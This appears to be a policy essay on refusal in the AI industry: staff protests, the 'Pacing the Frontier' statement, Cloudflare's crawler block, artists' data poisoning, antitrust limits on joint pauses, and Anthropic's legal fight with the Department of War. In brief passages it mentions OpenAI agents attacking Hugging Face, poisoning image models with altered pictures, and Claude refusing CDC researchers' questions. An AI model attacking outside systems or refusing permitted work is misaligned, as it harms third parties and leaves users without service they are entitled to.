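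In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons. Several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking the leaders of both companies to refuse the same demands. They argued that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that the others would give in. They didn't withhold any work themselves. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days and said the agreement kept similar limits.

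More than 600 Google employees then opposed a deal to let the Pentagon use Google's models for classified work, but Google signed it. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* cites a report that the terms exclude domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight, but give Google no right to veto the government's decisions. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) reports that seven AI companies had Pentagon agreements by early May, so the Pentagon would have had six other suppliers even if the Google employees had won.

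Some of Google DeepMind's British staff turned to a union, which could organise a refusal. In a vote among Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind, 98% backed seeking recognition, though these members may be a small part of the 1,000 or more staff the union wants to represent. The members want Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and American militaries, restore its old pledge on weapons, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds.

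Staff have also discussed "research strikes", in which they would keep working but avoid anything likely to greatly improve core products such as Gemini. This could hurt Google more than a short walkout would, because Gemini would fall behind competing models and Google would struggle to make up the lost time. But it would be difficult to organise. Google's AI researchers in other countries could carry on, and managers may not be able to tell whether a researcher is on strike or has run out of ideas.

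*Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that talks with Google DeepMind's management failed. On 12 November 2026 the unions Unite and the Communication Workers Union asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot on union recognition. Google DeepMind said it had listened to employees on both sides and acted in good faith. The ballot had not been held by 1 December, and *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that a simple majority of votes would secure recognition for 1,200 employees. If 601 people voted, 301 could win the ballot, but a research strike would probably need many more people.

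Semafor reports that British law limits a union's influence to matters such as working conditions, so a strike over which customers Google serves would be legally risky. The demand for a right to refuse projects partly avoids this problem, because it would make the freedom to object on moral grounds a term of employment. It would also make refusing safer for each engineer, although Google could still give the work to someone else.

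The only DeepMind staff known to have withheld their labour are those who resigned. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned over the company's military contracts. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) relays a BBC report of several such resignations. Objectors who resign can't join a later strike or vote in the union ballot.

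### "Pacing the Frontier"

"Pacing the Frontier", the largest joint statement by AI employees, asked for something different. Employees of the leading AI companies published it on 28 July 2026, warning that automated AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control the results. akrolsmir (2026) saved the list of signatories that day, when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. By the next day it had 1,224.

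The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, they didn't call for a stop or a pause. They didn't threaten to withhold work or ask their employers to do anything.

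The open letter's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Because the staff numbers include salespeople and lawyers, the share among researchers was probably higher.

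Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The employees therefore weren't pressuring their employers as the Maven protesters had. They argued that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, which is the critical-mass problem applied to companies instead of engineers.

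Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thought the statement played down the danger. He objected, for example, that it said only that society "may need" the option to buy time. thezvi replied that the cautious wording had allowed so many people to sign. A statement that many people sign for different reasons shows support, but it gives little idea of what they would do together if the government ignored them.

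It is hard to tell what the statement achieved. OpenAI paused some training that summer, but this was after its own agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei also cited that attack when he published a more specific proposal, the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September.

### How often staff pressure ends an AI project

Famous cases such as Maven don't show how often employees succeed. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) offers some evidence from a public database of AI incidents. Chappidi and Singh found 91 entries, out of 2,109, in which an organisation had abandoned an AI system. They then classified the reasons, allowing more than one per case.

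Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 cases. Stakeholder feedback, meaning pressure from people such as users, campaigners or employees, contributed to about half (the paper gives both 45 and 48). Chappidi and Singh did not count employees separately, but the pressure they describe as frequent came from the public, outside experts and journalists, so staff pressure probably contributed to well under half.

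The database would rarely include a project that engineers talked their manager out of, because its entries rely on public reports, and organisations had already put 85% of the abandoned systems into use. To look inside organisations, Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 abandoned projects. Technical difficulties, costs and changing priorities were the usual reasons for abandoning them. Feedback against building the system played a part in five. In three of those, the feedback came through consultation, which may have included employees. The other two involved resistance from users and the prospect of resistance from academics. None of the practitioners reported a strike or a staff protest.

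The survey is too small to give a reliable rate, and neither source includes a count of the staff campaigns that failed. Still, both suggest that employees may do better to point out costs and technical problems than to rely on moral objections alone. Chappidi and Singh also found that organisations often revive abandoned systems, for example in another city or after changing a feature.

### Websites that block AI crawlers

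Developers collect much of their training data with crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy them. A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but a crawler's operator can ignore the request. Cloudflare passes on traffic between visitors and about a fifth of all websites, so it can refuse to deliver a page to a crawler.

Cloudflare began to let customers block AI crawlers with one click in 2024, and more than a million did so within a year. On 1 July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers on new sites unless their owners chose to admit them. It also began testing a way for sites to charge crawlers for each page.

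The change matters because most people leave default settings alone. Before it, a site owner had to care about AI training, learn about the option and switch it on, and a developer hardly noticed losing one site among millions. Afterwards, owners who had never thought about AI training were refusing together. They didn't have to find or trust one another, since Cloudflare had made the choice for them and any owner could reverse it. The 20 objecting engineers lack this coordination. The change also gave Cloudflare a good deal of power over the terms on which AI companies get data, and a business interest in charging them.

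Cloudflare said in December 2025 that it had blocked 416 billion requests from AI bots since July. That count is a poor measure of what developers lost, because a crawler may request the same page many times and developers may already have older copies or get the text elsewhere. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the block made any model worse.

Some crawlers got round the block. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawler as an ordinary web browser and changing its network addresses. Cloudflare had created new websites and barred all crawlers from them, but Perplexity's service still gave details of the pages when asked about them. Perplexity disputed this and said Cloudflare had confused its traffic with another company's.

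When the default took effect, Google used the same crawler for its search engine and for the AI summaries above its search results, so it didn't need to disguise the crawler. A site that blocked it would have disappeared from Google search, and few publishers could accept that. Joint refusal by data owners was therefore least effective against one of the companies with the most computing power to train models.

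### Artists who withdraw their work

Taylor and colleagues describe two ways for artists to refuse AI developers their data. In a data strike, artists delete or withhold their work, as some fan fiction writers have done by taking stories off public websites. In data poisoning, they publish material that will spoil a model. Some fan fiction writers have written sexual stories for this purpose.

These tactics harm artists more than Cloudflare's block harms a website, which keeps its human readers when it blocks AI crawlers. A writer who deletes a story takes it away from readers too, and developers keep any copies they have already collected. Visual artists can leave their work online and use Glaze and Nightshade, programs that alter pictures in ways people hardly notice but models misread. Nightshade's developers could distort what an image model drew for a particular word with fewer than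 100 altered pictures. But in 2025 other researchers built a tool that finds and removes such alterations.

Artists also disagree about AI. Of the 15 that Taylor and colleagues interviewed, eight never used generative AI and nine disliked it to some degree, but two liked it. The researchers recruited through Reddit and Twitter, so the sample can't show what artists in general think. But even a small group chosen for a shared identity may not agree unanimously, as a complete data strike would require.

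Hollywood's writers did much better with an ordinary strike. They stopped work for 148 days in 2023, and their new contract bars studios from requiring writers to use AI. Unlike fan fiction writers, they had a union that already represented nearly all of them and employers who needed new scripts every week.

### Why rival companies can't simply agree to refuse

The Hollywood strike was lawful partly because American competition law largely exempts employees who act together over their own work. Competing companies have no such exemption. A company can generally choose its customers, so OpenAI was free to end its contract with Cursor under its terms. Agreeing with Anthropic and Google that none of them would supply Cursor would have carried a much greater legal risk.

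Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Lawfare explains that courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the reasons for them. Courts have changed their position over time on whether a joint refusal to deal, or group boycott, is illegal per se.

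The closest precedent for enforcing norms through refusal is *Fashion Originators' Guild v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941). Dress designers and textile makers refused to sell to shops that also sold copies of their designs. The guild inspected shops and held hearings for those it accused, and more than 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate. The Supreme Court ruled that the boycott was illegal even if the copying was too, and objected that the guild had in effect set up a private government. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), the Court ruled that appliance makers couldn't jointly refuse to sell to one small San Francisco shop, even though customers could buy the same goods at many others nearby.

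The Court later became less strict. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), it held that a buyers' cooperative's expulsion of a member wasn't illegal per se unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. A handful of small web hosts that agreed not to serve nudifiers might therefore have a reasonable defence. The largest chip makers, cloud providers and model developers would have a weaker one, because a refusal by them would be effective.

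A good cause doesn't necessarily make an agreement among competitors legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Twelve years later, the Court ruled against Washington lawyers who had jointly refused to defend poor clients until the city paid them more, and who argued that better pay would improve the defence.

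Supporters of a safety exception argue that AI is different. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, observes that the possible harms are catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies, so a court might be more lenient. The engineers could have made a similar argument, though, because a collapsing bridge also kills people outside the contract. AI's possible harms are larger, but no Supreme Court decision has excused a restraint between competitors on those grounds.

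Fear of competition law has already discouraged AI companies from working together against fraudulent customers, such as the Chinese developers accused of distilling American models through false accounts. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, who testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation together. This caution may be excessive, since the Supreme Court allowed cement makers in 1925 to exchange information about buyers who were defrauding them. AI companies would probably face little antitrust risk if they shared signs of fraud and each decided separately whether to close an account.

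### What a joint slowdown would need

A coordinated slowdown is also a joint refusal, because the companies would agree not to sell something they could have made. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that if tests show a model has a dangerous capability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They resume once they meet agreed safety standards. Felstead considers how American courts might treat different versions of such an agreement.

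| Version | Legal risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may continue |
| Developers sign an agreement with one another | High; a court may treat it as an illegal limit on output | The companies may cheat or face years of lawsuits |
| Each signs separately with the same auditor, who orders pauses | Lower, but one company's failed test still restricts the others | Depends on the auditor's access and independence |
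| A law requires every developer to pause | Very low | Congress would have to pass it |

The features that would make an agreement among rival developers to pause work also make it easier to prosecute. A developer will stop only if it knows what triggers a pause, can check that others have stopped and expects cheaters to be penalized. A plaintiff would use the written triggers, inspections and penalties to prove that competitors had restricted output.

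Even if federal agencies promised not to prosecute, customers and state attorneys general could still sue, and private plaintiffs who win can get triple damages. One such suit followed within days of Amodei's September essay. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers. The companies' leaders had publicly supported slowing down, but that doesn't prove they made an agreement.

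Existing antitrust protections are limited. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this protection as only partial. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan, but the review often takes months. Federal guidelines on cooperation between competitors would have given some reassurance, but aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the agencies withdrew them in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026.

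The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would go further. It would protect companies that jointly delay a model to address listed risks, such as help with biological weapons or AI that people can't switch off. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department first and, if sued, prove that they acted in good faith and solely to address those risks. The department could still ask a court to stop them. The Just Security article, written by people whose institute advised the bill's sponsors, calls abuse highly unlikely.

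The "solely" condition could be a serious problem. A developer that slows down spends less on computing and can sell its existing models for longer. If a finance director mentioned these savings in an email, a plaintiff could argue that safety wasn't the company's only purpose. A looser condition would make the protection more useful to honest companies but also easier for a cartel to exploit.

### The dispute over an exemption

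In his September essay, Amodei asked for a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of AI development. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California had already gone further on 3 September, when they called on developers to agree immediately on a pacing framework that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They think coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Their statement gives the companies no legal protection, because a state can shield competitors from federal antitrust law only through an official policy that it actively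 supervises.

People who otherwise agree on little oppose the companies' request for an exemption. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused the companies of forming a cartel (Loupia 2026, *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*). Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), published in the liberal Washington Monthly, calls the request "a ruse" and proposes ways to organise safety talks in the meantime.

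Their suspicion has some basis. The leading developers would keep their lead if everyone slowed down together, and a company that helps to write a safety threshold can influence when a smaller competitor's model reaches the market. But the leaders also have the most to lose from an effective pause, because they would miss out on sales of the models they didn't build. The best safeguard would probably be to let someone other than the developers set the threshold and decide when a pause ends.

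An American exemption also wouldn't bind other countries' authorities. Loupia cites as a warning the European Commission's 2021 fine of €875 million on BMW and Volkswagen, which had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. Those companies cooperated to make their products less clean than they could have been, whereas AI developers say they would cooperate to make theirs safer. The developers would still have to convince the Commission of that. Chinese developers would also have to join before the slowdown covered the whole frontier.

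## What can happen to a company that refuses, and who should decide?

A company that refuses a customer on its own faces little antitrust risk, but the customer may retaliate. Most customers can only sue or buy from someone else. A government can also tell other customers not to buy from the company, or try to force it to supply. In 2026 the US government tried to exclude Anthropic from all federal and defence business after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models.

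### Two limits in a military contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to DW, Anthropic was the only AI firm with clearance for confidential military use before the dispute.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave its commercial customers, and allowed it to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic always prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

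Anthropic couldn't technically enforce either limit. Claude ran on systems that the department and its contractors controlled, where Anthropic couldn't read users' questions, change the model or switch it off. Anthropic was therefore more like a developer whose licence forbids certain uses of an open-weight model than a company selling API access. If the department had broken the terms, Anthropic would have had to find out and then rely on its contract.

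In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law doesn't address, so a lawful use could still be an abuse. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

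### The ultimatum and the two designations

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he said, the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop it from working with any agency or defence partner, or it might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

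Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments that relied on them six months to switch. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The government had normally kept that label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

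On 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo justifying the designation, called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat. Negotiations continued, and on 4 March he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that one of the laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets an excluded company go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the other designation and the two public orders before Judge Rita Lin in California.

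On 26 March, Lin suspended all the measures before her. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during the war with Iran.

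### Why the two courts disagreed

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled against it by two votes to one.

| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk? | An "adversary" who may sabotage a system | "Any person" who may disrupt or manipulate it |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not once the military had installed it | Yes, because it trains the model and supplies new versions |
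| Why did the department act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic need a hearing first? | Yes, since nothing was urgent | No, a prompt chance to object afterwards was enough |

Most of the difference comes from the first row. Suppose one manufacturer secretly hides a fault in a military radio, and another openly sells a radio that won't transmit on certain channels. Both laws cover the hidden fault. On the majority's reading, the 2018 law also covers the openly limited radio if the limit could endanger an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the majority did not dispute Lin's reading of the older law or her finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. The majority held that the newer law doesn't require a bad motive.

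Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law did require malicious intent. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The judges disagreed about the government's motive partly because they were reviewing different actions, and not because of how the laws are worded. Lin's case included the posts in which Trump called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and Hegseth accused the company of arrogance. It also included Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, which the government conceded had no basis in law. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 act, which is easier to see as the end of a contract dispute.

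The judges also interpreted some of the same evidence differently. In 2025, Claude refused to answer some questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The majority took this as a sign that Claude might refuse in the middle of an operation. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic promptly worked with the government to fix the problem. She was also struck that the government changed its argument. Michael first warned that Anthropic could shut Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no such access, the government relied instead on the risk that a future version might contain sabotage. The department tests every new version before installing it.

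The majority's reading could apply to many other companies. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, ordinary model training, safety guardrails and contractual limits can now count as "manipulation" if they might disrupt a government function. Every leading AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. OpenAI runs its own safety software around the models it supplies to the department, so the department might be able to exclude OpenAI's products too.

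On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Foretek (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no question broad enough for the full court. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the president in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided on the request by early December.

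For now Anthropic has won one case and lost the other, and the exclusion under the 2018 act stands. The exclusion is narrower than the one Hegseth originally announced. A defence contractor can still use Claude for unrelated commercial work, and has to remove it from military contracts only when a contracting officer tells it to in writing. Steptoe adds that the department hadn't posted the formal order that would apply the exclusion broadly.

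### What the refusal cost and what it changed

Anthropic stood to lose much more than the $200 million agreement. It told Lin's court that the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it, worried about dealing with a company the government had blacklisted. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with the military.

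Those billions were a forecast of what would happen without the injunction. Anthropic has since said that the exclusion cost it billions in missed business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), which relays Al Jazeera and Reuters. No court has checked the figure. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion from investors when it listed its shares on 19 November. A start-up that depended on one government contract might not have survived the same treatment.

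Rivals quickly took Anthropic's place, and the contracts that OpenAI and Google signed reportedly keep similar limits. Anthropic's refusal may have made these limits easier for them to get, but neither company has published its full contract.

CNBC reported that the military still used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. The department had given itself until 30 September to finish removing them. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, which goes well beyond the two limits described in Lin's ruling. Other parts of the government wanted to keep working with the company, and news reports in April indicated that the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

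Anthropic therefore kept its model out of two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and later out of many military uses it had been willing to support. There is no public evidence that its refusal prevented either practice, or that the military has used a competitor's model for either one.

### Other ways a state can compel service

The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. The act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. In 2020 Trump invoked it to make General Motors produce ventilators.

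Applying the Defense Production Act to Claude would have raised the question of whether Anthropic's usage limits count as terms of sale, which no court has answered. The regulations let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were such terms, and the government could have replied that they were policy demands, unlike a price or a delivery date. Forcing Anthropic to drop a contract clause would at least have been practical, since the model could stay as it was. Forcing the company to retrain Claude to do something the model refuses to do would be harder to justify, because Anthropic would be making a product it doesn't sell.

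A president who acts without such a law has a weaker legal basis for doing so. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress.

Courts can sometimes order companies to provide technical help. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock the iPhone of a man who had carried out a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, arguing that the software would endanger every iPhone. The FBI dropped the case the following month after someone else got into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

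Governments can also forbid companies to obey another country's sanctions, as the European Union's blocking statute does for certain American ones. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended its contracts with the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under American sanctions. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that a company may normally end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying the American sanctions, it has to prove that it had another reason. A telephone company with a large American business could face American penalties for serving the bank and European penalties for refusing it.

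Standard contract terms may be the most effective method, though they are the least dramatic. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. A supplier that refuses the wording can't avoid it by selling to another part of the department. A large buyer that applies one rule to all its sellers has the same kind of power as a supplier with no competitors. By contrast, the order to suspend Fable 5 made Anthropic refuse customers it wanted to serve.

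### Who should write the rules?

The dispute over Claude is partly about who should decide how a country fights. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. Voters didn't elect Amodei and can't remove him. In the institute's view, a supplier that can withhold or restrict essential technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

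Anthropic agreed that the government makes military decisions, but said it couldn't in good conscience supply Claude for two of them. A refusal amounts to a veto only to the extent that the government can't buy a substitute. Anthropic's clearance gave it a head start in confidential work, so a sudden withdrawal could have hurt the department. But Anthropic had offered a transition, and Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, which undermines the claim that Anthropic held a veto.

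Other critics object to private enforcement whichever side the company takes. Natasha Tusikov, a Canadian scholar of internet regulation, studied informal agreements on counterfeit goods in her book *Chokepoints* (2016). Government officials had pressed payment firms, search engines and other internet companies to withdraw their services from suspected sellers. The companies acted on complaints from brand owners, without a court finding that anyone had broken the law, and a shop that was cut off from payments by mistake had few ways to object. Because the agreements were formally voluntary, legislators never voted on them.

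Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, is mainly concerned about speech. In *Old-School/New-School Speech Regulation* (2014) he contrasts punishing a speaker with pressuring the companies that carry the speech. One of his examples is WikiLeaks, which published secret American diplomatic cables in 2010. After American officials condemned it, Amazon stopped hosting the site, and PayPal, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling donations. The companies did this without a court order, which the government couldn't easily have obtained.

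American law forbids the cruder forms of such pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials can't coerce private companies into punishing speech on their behalf. The gun-rights group had accused a New York regulator of pressuring insurers and banks to drop it. Lin cited the case in ruling for Anthropic. But the protection is slow, since the events in *Vullo* dated from 2018, and it doesn't help if a company gives in to a hint that nobody can prove.

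Suppliers can also act arbitrarily without pressure from officials. In August 2017 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, dropped the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer. He told staff that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided to throw it off the internet, and added that "no one should have that power".

Defenders of refusal start from a company's ordinary freedom to choose its customers. A web host that had to serve every lawful customer would have to help organisations it finds repugnant. Defenders also argue that the law moves slowly, so a rule against refusing would leave victims waiting. Nudifier sites had been operating for years before Congress acted on sexual deepfakes in 2025, and Microsoft could withdraw services from Unit 8200 without waiting for a court to rule on surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank.

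Both arguments are stronger in some markets than in others. When a small web host turns away a customer, the customer loses perhaps a few days, and the host's reasons hardly matter to anyone else. But a business that both card networks turn away may have to close. The lack of alternatives that makes a refusal effective also makes a mistaken one harmful. So it would make sense to demand more justification from suppliers that are hard to replace, and to leave the others mostly alone.

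### Testing notice, appeal and independent review

Balkin has suggested that online platforms owe users something like due process, meaning they should explain their decisions and let people contest them. Proposals for suppliers are usually similar, calling for published rules, advance notice, a right of appeal and independent review.

Published rules help if they are specific. Microsoft could point to a clause against mass surveillance of civilians when it cut off Unit 8200. Payment processors pointed video game shops to a Mastercard rule about harm to its brand, but developers could tell very little from it about which games they could sell. Even clear rules don't settle a dispute about the rules themselves, as in the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, which knew exactly which two uses the company had ruled out.

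Advance notice gives a customer time to find a replacement or correct a mistake, but Civitai's users spent that time copying the models the site was about to delete. Notice would only have led the operators of fraudulent Claude accounts to collect answers faster.

Lin's ruling offers a reasonable standard. She held that, unless the matter is urgent, a government must notify an organisation before labelling it a security risk, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, at least in writing. A cloud provider could follow the same steps before dropping a large customer. In an emergency, it could act first and review the decision within a fixed number of days. Cloudflare, for example, could have dropped Kiwi Farms at once over the threat to life and let the owner contest the decision a week later.

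An appeal within the same company is cheap, but it mostly catches clerical errors. The EU's Digital Services Act requires more of online platforms, which must explain why they removed something, hear complaints, and engage with certified outside bodies if the user is still dissatisfied. Those bodies' decisions don't bind the platform, and the act doesn't cover payment firms or chip makers. Very small platforms are mostly exempt from the complaint procedures, which is sensible, because a firm as small as Civitai couldn't have run an appeals process for the owners of all the models it deleted.

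People who have no contract with the refuser need a right of appeal too. The shops that removed video games under pressure from payment firms could have appealed on the developers' behalf, but they had their own payment accounts to protect.

Courts are the most independent reviewers, and they can be quick or slow. Nayara Energy had its Microsoft services back within days of going to court in Delhi. In 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered a local payment company to resume processing donations for WikiLeaks, but by then more than two years had passed. None of these procedures helps much if the supplier's own government requires the refusal, because the supplier would break the law by serving the customer even if a review panel found that the customer had done nothing wrong.

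### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

In February 2025 Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, beginning with the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The court had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister. American companies then risked penalties for providing services to Khan.

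In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Many European officials concluded that Microsoft had cut off an international court on Washington's orders. Microsoft disputed this, saying it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the official under sanctions. Its statement didn't make clear who had disabled the account. That matters for judging Microsoft, but less for the court's planning, because an American order had led to the loss of an email account either way.

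In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the ICC would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package of open-source programs from a company the German government owns. The court has around 1,800 workstations, so the lost revenue would be very small for Microsoft. The court is allowed to keep and run its own copy of openDesk, so no government can cut off the software by giving orders to a single vendor.

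The court and its judges can't replace payment networks as easily as email. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge whom the United States sanctioned in August 2025, told Le Monde that companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. He could no longer use Visa or Mastercard, even in Europe, where many banks offer no other card network.

### Does using a chokepoint weaken it?

Customers who have seen a supplier refuse someone else have a reason to find another supplier before they need one. Microsoft evidently feared losing customers this way. On 30 April 2025, two weeks before the report about Khan's email, it promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, so that European partners could continue the service if it lost the case. In June a Microsoft executive told the French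 Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee American authorities would never obtain French data.

Some European governments are moving away from American technology providers. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's software to open-source programs in 2025. That October, the European Commission invited bids worth up to €180 million for cloud services that meet its tests of European control. It has also been preparing a law to expand the continent's computing capacity.

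These efforts are small compared with the market. According to Synergy Research Group, European providers' share of Europe's cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and was still about 15% in 2025, when Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 70%. Gaia-X, a project that France and Germany launched in 2020 to reduce this dependence, produced shared standards but no large European provider, and it admitted the American companies as members. Amazon has committed €7.8 billion to a separate European cloud in Germany, which European residents are to operate. That should protect customers from some accidents and data requests, but Amazon still has to obey American law.

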